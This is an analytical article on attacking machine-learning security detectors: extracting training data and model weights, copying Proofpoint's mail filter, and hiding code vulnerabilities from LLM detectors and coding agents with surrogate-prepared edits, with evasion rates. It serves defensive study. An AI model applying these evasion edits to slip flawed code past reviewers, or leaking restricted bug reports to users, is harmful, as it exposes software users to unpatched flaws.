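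Longer prompts also draw out more memorised text, according to earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, cited by Al Sahili and colleagues. A longer prompt leaves fewer plausible continuations. Thousands of programs could contain the line `char name[16];`, but perhaps only one also contains the 20 lines before it.

### Why a label reveals much less

The vulnerability predictors that Liao and colleagues attacked cannot write out a training function. If a predictor returns only "vulnerable" or "safe", the attacker must supply the code and learns at most one bit per query. A random ten-digit number contains about 33 bits, and a function contains far more. Most answers would also not help reconstruct the text, because a predictor can label a function correctly whether or not it saw that function in training. A model that writes text generates candidate code itself. *Your Code Secret Belongs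 to Me* (2023) warns that code completion tools can memorise even the passwords and keys that programmers leave in their code.

Classifiers can also be vulnerable to reconstruction. Al Sahili and colleagues cite an attack by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues that rebuilt images from a classifier's predictions, but it used confidence scores, which a label-only service does not return. Errors may also matter more in code, because a few wrong tokens can change its meaning, while an approximate image can still be recognisable.

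### A model trained on private bug reports

None of these studies recovered an unpatched vulnerability from a model, and none looked for one. The passwords and private key from Codex come closest, because a working password lets an attacker in even if the code has no flaws. Niu and colleagues did not try to log in with them, so it is unclear whether any still worked. They argue that a model that leaks public code probably leaks private code too. That is plausible, but private code usually exists in fewer copies, which makes memorisation less likely.

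Suppose a company fine-tunes a text-writing model on its bug reports, including one about the unfixed overflow in `save_name`. An attacker who knows the function's name and the usual layout of the company's reports could write the opening of such a report and let the model continue. The phone number results suggest that this could work, but they don't show how often it would work for bug reports, because a report is much longer than a phone number and the model has to get every token right to reproduce it exactly.

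The attacker doesn't need an exact copy of a flaw report, though. Any sentence explaining that a long name crashes the program would be enough, whereas a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. Tests that count only exact matches would therefore miss some dangerous leaks. Reports invented by the model would also be less of an obstacle than invented passwords, because an attacker with a copy of the program can test a suspected flaw on their own computer. Testing a password usually means trying it on a live system and risking being noticed.

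Researchers would have trouble proving that such a leak came from memory, because a capable model might spot the overflow by reading `save_name`. They would need to compare the model with one trained on the same data without the report. Memorised reports would be most useful to an attacker when the model couldn't have found the flaw itself, either because the flaw is subtle or because the attacker doesn't have the source code to give the model.

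### Keeping flaws out of the training data

Operators can filter what a model writes, but filters for exact copies miss paraphrases. *CodexLeaks* suggests that such filters may also have contributed to the leaks it found about other people. *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* found that changing how a model chooses its tokens can reduce membership leakage. Someone who steals the weights can avoid both measures, so controlling what enters the training data is safer.

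The most direct rule is to leave every flaw out of the training data until it has been patched. *Less, but Stronger* (2023) describes how software companies already ask people to report security bugs privately, and publish the details once a patch is ready. A training rule could follow the same schedule, with an extra delay for customers to install the patch. The model would then learn about new kinds of flaw later. The rule would also miss some flaws, because people who report bugs don't always realise that a bug affects security.

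Removing duplicates should also help. Al Sahili and colleagues did not test this, but their results show that repetition can make text easier to extract. Exact duplicates are easy to find, but records that describe the same flaw in different words are harder to detect. Even perfect removal would leave one copy, which was enough to expose a third or more of the phone numbers. Developers could add differential privacy to limit that copy's influence on the model.

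Developers can also strip secrets from the text before training. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) found that removing personal data reduces leaks but does not prevent them. Vulnerabilities are harder to remove than passwords. A program can replace a password with a blank and leave the rest of the report useful, but in a report on `save_name`, the sensitive part is the explanation of what goes wrong, which is also what the model is supposed to learn from.

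### Microsoft's title-only classifier

Microsoft used much less of each report when it trained a classifier to separate security bugs from other bugs. In *Identifying Security Bug Reports Based on Report Titles and Noisy Data*, Pereira and Christiansen trained it on about 1.07 million report titles from 2015 to 2018, each around ten words long. They said they could not use the full reports for privacy reasons, because the reports held passwords, encryption keys and similar details. They did not mention keeping unfixed flaws secret.

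A title such as "Long name overflows buffer in save_name" can still reveal a flaw. Other parts of the design offered more protection, apparently by accident. The researchers removed file paths and any word that appeared fewer than five times in the whole collection, which would probably have removed `save_name`. Their best model, a logistic regression, gives each remaining word a weight and adds up the weights. It does not store word order and cannot write text. Someone who stole it would get a list of words that suggest a security bug, perhaps including the names of unreleased products, but no complete titles.

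The classifier found 93.5% of the security bugs and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the others, an accuracy of about 93% on the paper's data. When Microsoft (2020) publicly announced the system, it claimed 99% accuracy and cited a collection of 13 million work items, but did not explain the difference. The company also said security experts had approved the training data, although they reviewed only a sample.

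A company could use a similar classifier to find security reports filed as ordinary bugs and keep them out of another model's training data. Suppose it checks 10,000 reports, of which 500 describe security flaws. At Microsoft's published rates, it would catch about 468 of them, miss 32 and hold back about 700 harmless reports. That might be an acceptable way to reduce the risk, but descriptions of 32 unrepaired flaws could still end up in the weights.

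Using only bug report titles can make a classifier much less accurate. *Early Detection of Security-Relevant Bug Reports using Machine Learning* (2021) reported a best F-score of 0.71 with titles alone and 0.97 with full reports. Microsoft's researchers could not make this comparison because they did not have the full reports. Their much larger collection may have made up for some of the missing detail.

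### Looking up records when they are needed

A model that writes detailed bug reports needs more than titles, but it doesn't have to learn the sensitive details in training. The company can keep them in a database and look them up at run time. When a developer asks about `save_name`, the software checks which reports that developer may read, finds the relevant ones and adds them to the model's prompt. The reports stay out of the weights, so the company can withdraw access or delete a report immediately, without retraining the model.

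The check has to use the developer's permissions. If the model can search the whole database for every user, any user might persuade it to reveal a report they are not allowed to read. The company also has to protect the prompts, answers and logs, because any of them may contain the report. Even a correct permission check cannot stop an agent from copying details of an open flaw into a public comment while helping an authorised developer.

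## Security classifiers that were reverse engineered in use

The closest real-world precedents for copying a flaw-finding model come from email filters and malware detectors. This evidence is indirect because neither looks for vulnerabilities in source code. But both contain classifiers that separate dangerous inputs from harmless ones, as vulnerability predictors do, and attackers have the same reason to learn which dangerous inputs get through.

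### The copied mail filter

Proofpoint is a security company whose software filters its customers' incoming email. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code that collected the filter's scores and used them to train a "copy-cat model".

The scores came from email headers, the technical lines that travel with a message and that mail programs normally hide. The filter wrote its scores there so that customers could see them in their other systems. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how an outsider could get the scores. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, the filter could score the message and pass it to the customer's mail server, which would return it to the sender as undeliverable with the scores still attached. The message and its scores together made one training example.

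PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of a case study by the research organisation MITRE, describes the next steps. The researchers compared the scores and chose one that was closely related to several others and usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in a message, ignoring their order. They could then test as many messages as they liked on the network without sending anything to Proofpoint. After finding which words raised or lowered the network's predicted score, they wrote malicious emails that scored well on the real filter.

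Proofpoint disputed how much this achieved. According to the company, the copied engine detected only spam, not viruses or other malware, and the product did not use the chosen score directly to block messages. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time. According to the MITRE case study, the researchers bypassed the live system, but neither the study nor the summary by AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, gives the share of messages that got through. Both accounts could be right, because an intermediate score can still guide an attacker if it rises and falls with the final one.

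### Why the case got a CVE number

The CVE list gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own number. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) says that an attacker could use the Proofpoint filter's scores to build a copy of the filter, then use the copy to craft emails that the filter would score favorably. The flaw was an early CVE entry for a machine-learning model.

The list can include such a case because a vulnerability does not have to be a programming error. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop, uses a definition that includes configuration and design decisions that let someone violate a security policy. The Proofpoint case was also easier to record than most attacks on models because it involved a named commercial product, a known range of versions, and steps that customers could take. They could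 reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached their mail server, or stop adding the scores to messages. Proofpoint said that removing the scores did not make the product less effective.

Both repairs closed the leak without changing the model. A weakness in the model itself is harder to repair. Musser and colleagues point out that the developers may have to retrain the model, which can be expensive and can make it worse at handling ordinary inputs. Neither repair could take back scores that an attacker had already collected, but a copy goes out of date as the filter changes. IEEE Spectrum has since reported that Proofpoint updates its models every 2.5 days and combines many detection methods.

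In other ways, the case fitted the system badly. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low". That rating reflects a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability, so it covers the leaked scores but not any malicious mail they might help get through. NIST filed the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", a category for programs that compare two things wrongly.

### How scores reveal a simple model

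A small example shows why scores give so much away. Imagine a mail filter that looks for only two words. The input x₁ is 1 if a message contains the first word and 0 if it does not, and x₂ does the same for the second word. The filter calculates a logit,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and lets the message through if z is above zero. The weights w₁ and w₂ are 2 and −1, and the offset b is 0.5. The attacker knows none of these numbers but can send three messages and read the logits.

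| Message contains | Input | Logit | What the attacker works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | (0, 0) | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| First word only | (1, 0) | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| Second word only | (0, 1) | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The attacker now has the entire model and can predict its output for a message nobody has sent. A message with both words would score 1.5, so adding the first word gets a message past the filter when the second word would otherwise have blocked it. An attacker could recover all the weights of a 5,000-word filter of this type with 5,001 messages. Microsoft's best classifier for bug report titles was also a logistic regression, so the same method would work on it if an attacker could submit titles and see exact scores.

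Returning probabilities instead of logits gives little protection, because the attacker can convert them back with z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Rounding doesn't help much either. If the probabilities were rounded to two decimal places, the three answers would be 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and the attacker would calculate weights of about 1.95 and −0.98.

Returning only "pass" or "block" hides far more. The attacker would see pass, pass and block, and learn that the second word counts against a message but not whether the first word can offset it. Weights of 0.1 and −5 would give the same three answers, but that filter would block a message containing both words. The attacker needs more queries to tell the two filters apart. Even so, attackers have sometimes made almost identical copies from output labels alone, as Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) note in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey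 of more than 100 papers on stealing models and preventing it.

### Approximate copies of larger models

The exact method works because each word always changes the logit by the same amount. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others. Even a single unit of the kind many networks use is enough to break the method:

z = 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The same three messages now return 0, 2 and 0. The attacker would infer weights of 2 and 0 with no offset. They would then expect a message with both words to score 2, but it actually scores 0.

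A fourth message would expose the mistake, but the number of word combinations grows too quickly for an attacker to try them all. Fifty words allow about a million billion combinations. Different weights can also produce identical outputs, as 4 · max(0, (x₁ − x₂)/2) does here, so an attacker who knew every output still could not tell which weights the network stores. According to IEEE Spectrum, Proofpoint's recent models have about 300 million weights.

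Attackers therefore usually settle for a surrogate that behaves like the original. They collect inputs, record the target's answers and train their own model to reproduce those answers, as Pearce and Landers did. For language models, developers call this distillation. The surrogate can have a different design from the target. To use fewer queries, an attacker can choose the inputs whose answers would improve the surrogate most, a method called active learning. Inputs that the surrogate classifies with low confidence are usually more useful than those it classifies with high confidence.

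Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish a copy's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original. Suppose a mail filter and its copy each judge 90% of messages correctly. They agree on every message if they make the same mistakes, but on only 80% if they have no mistakes in common, in which case an attacker can't use the copy to find messages that the filter misjudges. Accuracy is enough for someone who just wants a free mail filter, but getting past this particular filter requires a copy with high fidelity.

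Most tests of approximate copying have used standard collections of images. In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) reran a set of published copying attacks and got accuracies of 92% to 94% under the original test conditions. The same software could not load any of the eight models they tried from real phone apps. The Proofpoint case is therefore more valuable as evidence, despite its missing success rate, because its researchers copied a commercial product they did not control.

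### Reading a detector on the customer's machine

Pearce and Landers had no access to the filter itself, so they had to work from its scores. Endpoint-security software watches files and programs for signs of an attack. It runs on the customer's own computers, so anyone who obtains it can study it directly. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) reports on five commercial products that TrustedSec, a security services company, examined internally.

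These products often have to make decisions on the computer they protect, so at least part of their decision logic must be stored there. Elze says this logic can include detection rules, scoring thresholds, lists of trusted programs and small machine-learning classifiers. Vendors encrypt or disguise some of this material, but he says a single decryption step turned some vendors' rules into readable source code. The customer's settings, which control what the product checks, were often readable too. Together, these files can show an attacker what a detector looks for and what it ignores. A vulnerability predictor installed on programmers' laptops would be exposed in the same way.

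According to Elze, this kind of analysis used to take skilled reverse engineers weeks, and language models cut it to days. The models mapped the parts of each product, summarised them and compared successive versions, while a person checked the results. Comparing versions is useful because a new rule can reveal a gap the vendor has just closed, which remains open for customers who have not updated. Elze says the same methods worked on different vendors' products with only small adjustments.

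He also says the analysis can uncover ordinary vulnerabilities in the products, which are large programs with extensive control over the computers they protect. A language model used this way is a flaw-finding model examining another detector.

The evidence for the time saved is weak. Elze does not name the products, give separate times for them or say how often the language models were wrong. He mainly compares weeks with days, but he ends by comparing months with days. He describes no attack that relied on such an analysis, and TrustedSec has a commercial interest in persuading companies that their current protection is inadequate. A fairer test would be to give the same unfamiliar product to two equally skilled teams, let only one use a language model, and check both teams' findings.

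### Protecting a model that customers hold

A vendor that ships a model can encrypt its file, obfuscate it or run it in protected hardware. Nayan and colleagues reviewed these defences and tested several. The models they studied came from phone apps and were not necessarily related to security, but their vendors also had to hide a model on a device that someone else controls.

Many app developers had not tried to protect their models. Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. An existing tool extracted 33.83% of the distinct models in readable form and 48.81% of all copies, so the unprotected models appeared in more apps on average than the others.

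Encryption would have stopped this bulk collection with little delay to the app. On a Pixel 6 phone, decrypting a one-megabyte model file took 0.02 seconds. But the app needs a key to decrypt the model, and earlier researchers had found keys in the same download. Even if the key is well hidden, the app usually has to place a decrypted copy in memory before it can run the model. A tool called ModelXtractor had previously copied models from memory even when their developers had used three layers of encryption.

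Nayan and colleagues tried that tool on ten encrypted models and recovered none that was both complete and useful. However, the obstacles were mostly practical. Some apps would not run with the monitoring software, some never activated their models, and some required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. An attacker who was already a customer would have met that last requirement, so the ten failures are weak evidence that encryption protects a model in use. They do suggest that taking models from memory is slow and that an attacker must repeat it for each app.

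Obfuscation leaves a model usable but makes it hard to interpret. Some tools convert the model into program code or remove readable names from its file, and others make it return meaningless answers unless the app supplies a secret. Understanding disguised software is the type of work that Elze says language models have made faster. An attacker may not need to understand the model, because they could run the original app, record its answers, and train a surrogate on them without reading the weights.

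Protected hardware keeps the model in memory that the rest of the device is not supposed to be able to read. Data-centre operators call this approach confidential computing. On phones, these protected areas tend to be small and slow, so a large model may not fit. The ShadowNet system puts only the most sensitive parts of the model there and disguises the weights it sends to the ordinary graphics chip. Nayan and colleagues reproduced its published results on three standard models but could not test it on models from real apps. Preparing a model took a lot of manual work, including splitting it into parts and writing separate programs for the protected and unprotected sides.

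Keeping the model on a server keeps its weights from customers, but they then have to send their data to the vendor and wait for an answer. For a flaw-finding model, that data could be unreleased source code, which many companies would be reluctant to share. The vendor still has to protect the answers, because a model can be copied without its weights, as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's filter.

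A vendor can watch for queries that look like an attempt to copy its model, or give misleading answers to them. PRADA, which looks for unusual sequences of queries, often detected every attack in its tests, but Nayan and colleagues note that attackers can evade it with natural-looking inputs. Another defence, called adaptive misinformation, returns wrong answers when an input looks unlike the data the model normally receives. In published tests, it reduced the accuracy of an attacker's copy to 14.3%. This defence would be dangerous in a security product because unusual code may contain a flaw that nobody has seen before, and a legitimate customer who submitted it could be deliberately given the wrong answer that it is safe.

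### The argument over secrecy

Security engineers have long held that a defence should work even when attackers know how it works. A good cipher, for example, remains secure when its design is public, as long as the key is secret. Elze applies similar reasoning to detectors and calls protection that depends on hidden logic "temporary friction". He also argues that vendors who refuse to sell to researchers limit honest scrutiny without stopping attackers, who can find copies elsewhere.

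But a detector has nothing quite like a cipher's key, which the owner can replace if it leaks. If a detector's weights leak, the vendor has to retrain it, and the new version may have many of the same blind spots. CSET's point about Rice's theorem also implies that every detector misses something, so an attacker with a complete copy can search for those misses in private. A vendor therefore can't publish a detector and expect it to resist attack as well as a published cipher does.

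This is the best reason to keep at least some details secret. The MITRE guidance reproduced by PromptRiskDB recommends publishing less about a model, making its outputs less precise and limiting the number of queries, because each makes an accurate copy harder to build. The Proofpoint case supports the advice about outputs, because customers could remove the scores without weakening the filter.

How much secrecy delays an attacker matters more or less depending on how often the detector changes. Suppose a vendor replaces its detection rules every 20 working days. If an attacker needs 15 days to understand the rules, the results are useful for five days. If a language model cuts the analysis to three days, they are useful for 17. The attacker may also keep an advantage after the update if the vendor has not noticed the gap the attacker found and the new rules leave it open.

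Vendors can use language models to look for the same gaps, and they have source code and test data that attackers usually lack. Proofpoint says it uses advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos to test its own defences. Elze nevertheless expects attackers to stay ahead, because they can use a discovery within days, while vendors often take weeks or months to test a fix and deliver it to every customer. His argument is weaker for detection rules that a vendor can update centrally. Proofpoint said in 2020 that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, although fast updates only help once the vendor knows what to change.

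Customers can also depend less on a detector's secrets. Elze recommends protections that work even if the attacker knows everything the detector misses, such as allowing only approved programs to run and monitoring accounts for unusual sign-ins. Programmers can protect `save_name` in a similar way. Many compilers, which turn source code into a working program, can add a check that stops the program when it detects that a copy has overrun its buffer. The check works whether or not a flaw-finding model noticed the missing length limit. A long name could still crash the program, but using it to break in would be much harder.

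## Using a copied detector to learn what another one misses

Pearce and Landers used their copy of Proofpoint's mail filter as a surrogate, to work out what the real filter would let through. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tried a similar approach on language models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Their surrogate was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a code-writing model with 14 billion weights that anyone can download, rather than a copy of any detector they attacked.

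### Hiding a flaw that a detector has already found

Some software projects automatically scan every proposed change and block any that the scanner flags. Suppose a contributor submits `save_name` and the scanner labels it vulnerable. The contributor wants to alter the code until it passes the scan, while leaving the overflow in place.

Sun and colleagues collected 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three public datasets and asked six language models to label each one "vulnerable" or "benign". They attacked only the functions a model had flagged, since an attacker does not need to hide a flaw the model already misses.

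The researchers used five kinds of edit. One changes a name, and the others add text that the compiler discards or code that never runs. None should change what the program does, so `save_name` would still overflow. Each edit contained a short text that pushed the surrogate towards "benign". The researchers chose this text using ten functions and reused it on all the others. Text that works on thousands of unrelated functions exposes a general weakness in the model. For three of the six models, they also prepared edits using the model's own weights.

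Their main measure is complete resistance. Let D be the flawed functions that a model flags in their original form, and let Rₖ be the functions in D that it still flags after edit k. Then

complete resistance = |R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ ∩ R₄ ∩ R₅| / |D|

If a model flags 100 flawed functions and 60 stay flagged under every kind of edit tested, its complete resistance is 60%. A function that stays flagged under four kinds of edit but not the fifth does not count, because the attacker needs only one that works. Testing a sixth kind could lower the score but never raise it.

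### How many detections survived

The table shows how often each model flagged flawed and harmless functions before any edits, and the share of detected flaws that at least one edit then hid.

| Model | Flawed functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | Evaded with the surrogate's edits | Evaded with edits made on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 99.68% | 99.87% |
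| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 95.00% | 99.88% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | Not reported | 87.72% | 90.39% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 99.38% | Renaming only |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 87.00% | Not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 44.04% | Not tested |

CodeAstra, a small model trained to detect vulnerabilities, flagged 3,454 of the flawed functions. When the researchers attacked it directly, only 4 of those (0.12%) stayed flagged under every edit. This rate, called complete resistance, was highest for GPT-5-mini, at 56%, and was 13% for GPT-4o.

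CodeAstra could barely tell flawed functions from harmless ones before the attack, so its collapse is less dramatic than it looks. It flagged harmless functions slightly more often than flawed ones, and many of its 3,454 detections probably came from labelling most code as vulnerable. The other models did better, but none was a reliable detector. The experiment shows that small edits can easily change such a model's answer. It is weaker evidence of how well those edits would hide a flaw from a detector that accurately separates dangerous code from safe code.

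The figures of 87% for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-5-mini also depend on the attacker being able to try all five edits and see which one works. The best single edit evaded GPT-4o for 72% of detected flaws and GPT-5-mini for 28%. A project could therefore benefit somewhat from limiting how often a contributor may resubmit rejected code. But if it scans with a commercial model, an attacker can buy access to the same model and test the edits there first. Keeping the project's instructions to the model private may not help much, because two kinds of edit still worked more than 97% of the time when the researchers reworded their question.

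### What secrecy of the weights is worth

Hiding the weights seems to have achieved very little. Attackers using an unrelated public model already reached evasion rates of 95.00% against CodeAstra and 87.72% against StarCoder2. Access to the detectors' own weights raised those rates to 99.88% and 90.39%.

The surrogate still mattered, because random edits were much weaker. Random text in a comment hid 13.2% of detected flaws, compared with 91.5% for text prepared on the surrogate. That comparison favors the surrogate, because the 91.5% comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model in the same family. Prepared comment text hid only 4% of StarCoder2's detections. Renaming prepared on the surrogate hid 4.7% of CodeAstra's detections and 1.3% of StarCoder2's, both below the lowest reported rate for random renaming, which was about 7%.

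An attacker can get around this unevenness by trying several kinds of edit. Wu and colleagues found GPT-4o the most robust of the models they tested, but they wrote their edits by hand and averaged the results. Sun and colleagues prepared their edits on a surrogate model and counted an attack as successful if any of the five edits worked, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

Access to the weights made a much greater difference for individual kinds of edit. Renaming worked on 85.4% of CodeAstra's detections when it was prepared using that model's weights, up from 4.7% without them. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the rate rose from 26.9% to 92.6%. Sun and colleagues describe this gap as the security gained by restricting access. Most of that gain does not appear in the overall figures because an attacker without the weights could use a different edit.

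Keeping a detector's weights secret should therefore help more once a defender has blocked the easy edits. Suppose a project strips comments and compiler directives before scanning, leaving attackers only renaming and adding code that never runs. If StarCoder2's rates stayed the same on the stripped code, the surrogate's edits would hide at most 2.9% of the flaws StarCoder2 detects, while an attacker with the weights could hide at least 32.9%. Secrecy would help CodeAstra much less, because one of the remaining edits worked on 72% of its detections without access to its weights.

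The size of the surrogate matters too. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, renaming prepared on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights worked only 6% to 7% of the time, about as often as the weakest random renaming. But a larger surrogate helped little against GPT-5-mini, where preparing the renaming on the 32-billion-weight model raised its success rate only from 10.6% to 13.4%.

### Limits of the experiment

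Each model saw one function at a time, without the rest of the program. It had no tools, and neither conventional analysis nor a human reviewer checked its verdict. A reviewer might have been suspicious of the prepared text, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge often looks unnatural and could break a project's naming rules.

The researchers used a compiler to check that the edited code remained valid. In a test on 1,434 functions, four of the five kinds of edit never caused an error, but renaming broke about 9% of the functions, which the researchers counted as failed attacks. They did not run the functions, so they haven't confirmed that every edited program behaves like the original.

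Most of the results also come from a single run. The researchers repeated one attack, renaming with access to the weights, using three different sets of functions to prepare it. Its success rate on CodeAstra averaged 80.7%, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. StarCoder2's small overall gain from access to its weights could easily be due to chance.

### Tests on agents in 2026

An agent can run the code, which should make misleading text less effective. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 40 real JavaScript applications averaging about 37,000 lines each. Each application had one known vulnerability that became public only after the tested models were released, so the agents are unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

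Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, found all 40 vulnerabilities in the original programs but only 45% of them after the researchers altered the programs. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, fell from 62.5% to 30%. The other two agents lost about 60% of their detections. All 40 vulnerabilities still worked in the altered programs, which passed all of their projects' tests.

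Tian and colleagues had developed their changes on different programs by watching a single agent, Claude Code running on the cheaper model GLM-5.3. This work cost about $730 and took 433 hours of computing. As in the experiment on isolated functions, what they learned from one system carried over to others. When they let a language model rewrite the programs freely, without these lessons, Codex found just as many vulnerabilities as before.

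The researchers present the method as a defence. A developer who doesn't know where a program's flaws are would alter the code before releasing it, so that attackers' agents find fewer of them. The researchers admit that someone could use the same changes to hide flaws from legitimate reviewers, and they plan to vet anyone who asks for the software. Even when a developer uses the method as intended, it would also make flaws harder to find for independent researchers who might have reported them.

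Ordinary programming can have a similar effect. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, collected 21 common ways programmers reorganise C and C++ code, such as moving repeated lines into a shared function. They didn't design these changes to mislead any model. An agent had to produce an input that triggered the program's known vulnerability. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code and in an average of 36.8% on the reorganised code. GPT-6 Sol lost about 40% of its successes and Claude Opus 5 about a third. Even with four times the budget, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 20 percentage points below its original score.

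The researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form, which may explain part of this drop. If an agent's success depends partly on how the code is arranged, this choice favours the original arrangement, and almost any change will look harmful. When Zhu and colleagues reversed four of their changes on a small set of tasks, the reversed versions also lowered success. Including tasks that the agent had failed in their original form would show how often reorganising code makes a flaw easier to find.

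Even so, an agent's failure to find a flaw in one version of a program is weak evidence that the flaw isn't there. A defender could scan several versions of the same program and combine the findings.

### Cleaning code before the scan

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, removing comments and compiler directives reduced the success of three of the five kinds of edit to zero. The researchers warn that it also changes a model's results on ordinary code, though in their tests those changes were often improvements. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detected 5% more flaws and raised slightly fewer false alarms. CodeAstra's detections hardly changed, but its false alarms fell from 70% to 63%. Llama3.1-8B detected 9% more flaws, with a small rise in false alarms. A bigger problem is that compiler directives can determine which parts of a program are built, so without them the scanner might analyze a different program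 from the one customers run.

A more thorough cleaning step could also replace every name with a neutral one and delete code that can never run. This would remove the attacker's text, but also names that help a model follow the program. Sun and colleagues tried only a mild version. They randomly changed up to two names in each of five copies of a function, had the model judge each copy, and took the majority verdict. With CodeAstra, successful evasion fell only from 85.4% to 82.7%.

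Cleaning altered code before searching it also works poorly when the changes look like normal programming. Zhu and colleagues let an agent rewrite the code first and told it which kind of change they had made. This raised its success rate by 25.9 percentage points on artificial changes but by only 3.5 on ordinary reorganisation. After Tian and colleagues described their methods to Codex and removed comments and unused code, it found 42.5% of the vulnerabilities, up from 30% but still below the 62.5% it found in the unaltered code.

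### Training on altered code

Developers can also train a detector on altered examples with the correct labels. Sun and colleagues did this with Llama3.1-8B and then prepared new edits against the retrained model. Edits hidden in comments, which had worked on 42% of detections, now worked on 0.16%, but the success rate of renaming rose from 43% to 90%. The share of detections that withstood all five edits rose from 0.13% to 3.88%, while the share of flawed functions that the model detected fell from 31% to 25%. After retraining, only about one flawed function in 100 was both detected and safe from all five edits.

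One older study suggests that this kind of training could also make models easier to copy. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) trained image classifiers to resist misleading changes to pictures, then copied them by training new models on their answers. Copies of the resistant classifiers were up to 1.2 times as accurate as copies of ordinary ones, and could require less than three-quarters as many queries. On one set of photographs of house numbers, 15,000 queries produced a copy with 57% accuracy from an ordinary classifier and up to 65% from a resistant one. With 50,000 queries, the gap narrowed to 84% against 87%. Copies of the resistant classifiers also inherited much of their resistance.

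Khaled and colleagues tested only images, so this trade-off may not apply to code. If it does, it would matter most to a company that wants to keep others from copying its detector's abilities. It would be a weaker reason to leave blind spots unfixed, because attackers can already find many of them with an unrelated surrogate.

### Combining different tools

A second language model would catch some of the flaws the first one misses. The single edit that worked best against both GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini hid 72% of the flaws GPT-4o had detected and 28% of those GPT-5-mini had detected. If the models' failures were independent, that edit would hide from both of them about 20% of the flaws both had originally flagged. The real figure could be higher, because the same text works on both. A project that blocked code whenever either model flagged it would also reject at least 54% of harmless functions,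 because GPT-5-mini alone wrongly flags that many.

Conventional tools are a better complement because they have different weaknesses. A fuzzer runs the compiled program, so comments and misleading names don't affect it. But it has to reach the vulnerable function with an input that triggers the flaw, and it can miss serious flaws that never cause a crash, such as a missing permission check. Sun and colleagues did not test detectors combined with conventional tools, so it is unknown how many of the hidden flaws a fuzzer would have caught.

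## Copying a model's skill through its answers

Sun and colleagues used a surrogate to learn what other detectors would miss. An attacker who wants the skill itself could try distillation, which developers often use legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether outsiders could distill a commercial model by paying for its answers. They targeted OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is now outdated, and copied general programming skills rather than flaw-finding.

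### How the copy was made

The researchers sent text-davinci-003 queries that each combined an instruction, such as a request to summarise some code in one sentence, with an item from a public collection. They filtered out code that broke the grammar of its programming language, along with summaries that were too short or too long. They then trained two small public models, CodeT5 and CodeBERT, on the remaining answers. Each task took between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, and training took less than five and a half hours on average.

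The three tasks were writing code from a description, translating Java into C#, and summarising code. The table gives the results for CodeT5, which has 220 million weights. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer.

| Task | text-davinci-003 | CodeT5 trained on its answers | CodeT5 trained on public answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 27.5 | 24.8 | 11.5 |
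| Translating code | 69.2 | 72.2 | 27.2 |
| Summarising code | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.3 |

In the last column, CodeT5 learned from the answers that came with the public collection. Training on OpenAI's answers instead more than doubled its score on the first two tasks but made little difference to its summaries. With only about 100 queries, the copy scored 42% higher at writing code than the version trained on the whole public collection.

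The copy scored higher than the original on two tasks, but this does not show that it is better at programming, because none of the scores measures whether the code works. The original also lost marks for writing long summaries when the reference summaries were short. Adding sample translations to the queries raised the copy's translation score from 36 to 72, and some of that gain may have come from matching the expected format.

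Li and colleagues then used a copy to mislead the original. They looked for the parts of a program that most affected the copy's summary and changed them without changing what the program did. Of these altered programs, 9.5% made text-davinci-003 give a wrong summary in all three attempts, and another 4.8% did so at least once. Two earlier methods that also preserved a program's meaning never succeeded in all three attempts. The researchers tried at most 90 altered programs per method, so 9.5% is only about nine programs. The result still suggests that an attacker can use a copy to find the original's weaknesses, as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's mail filter.

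### Small detectors taught by larger models

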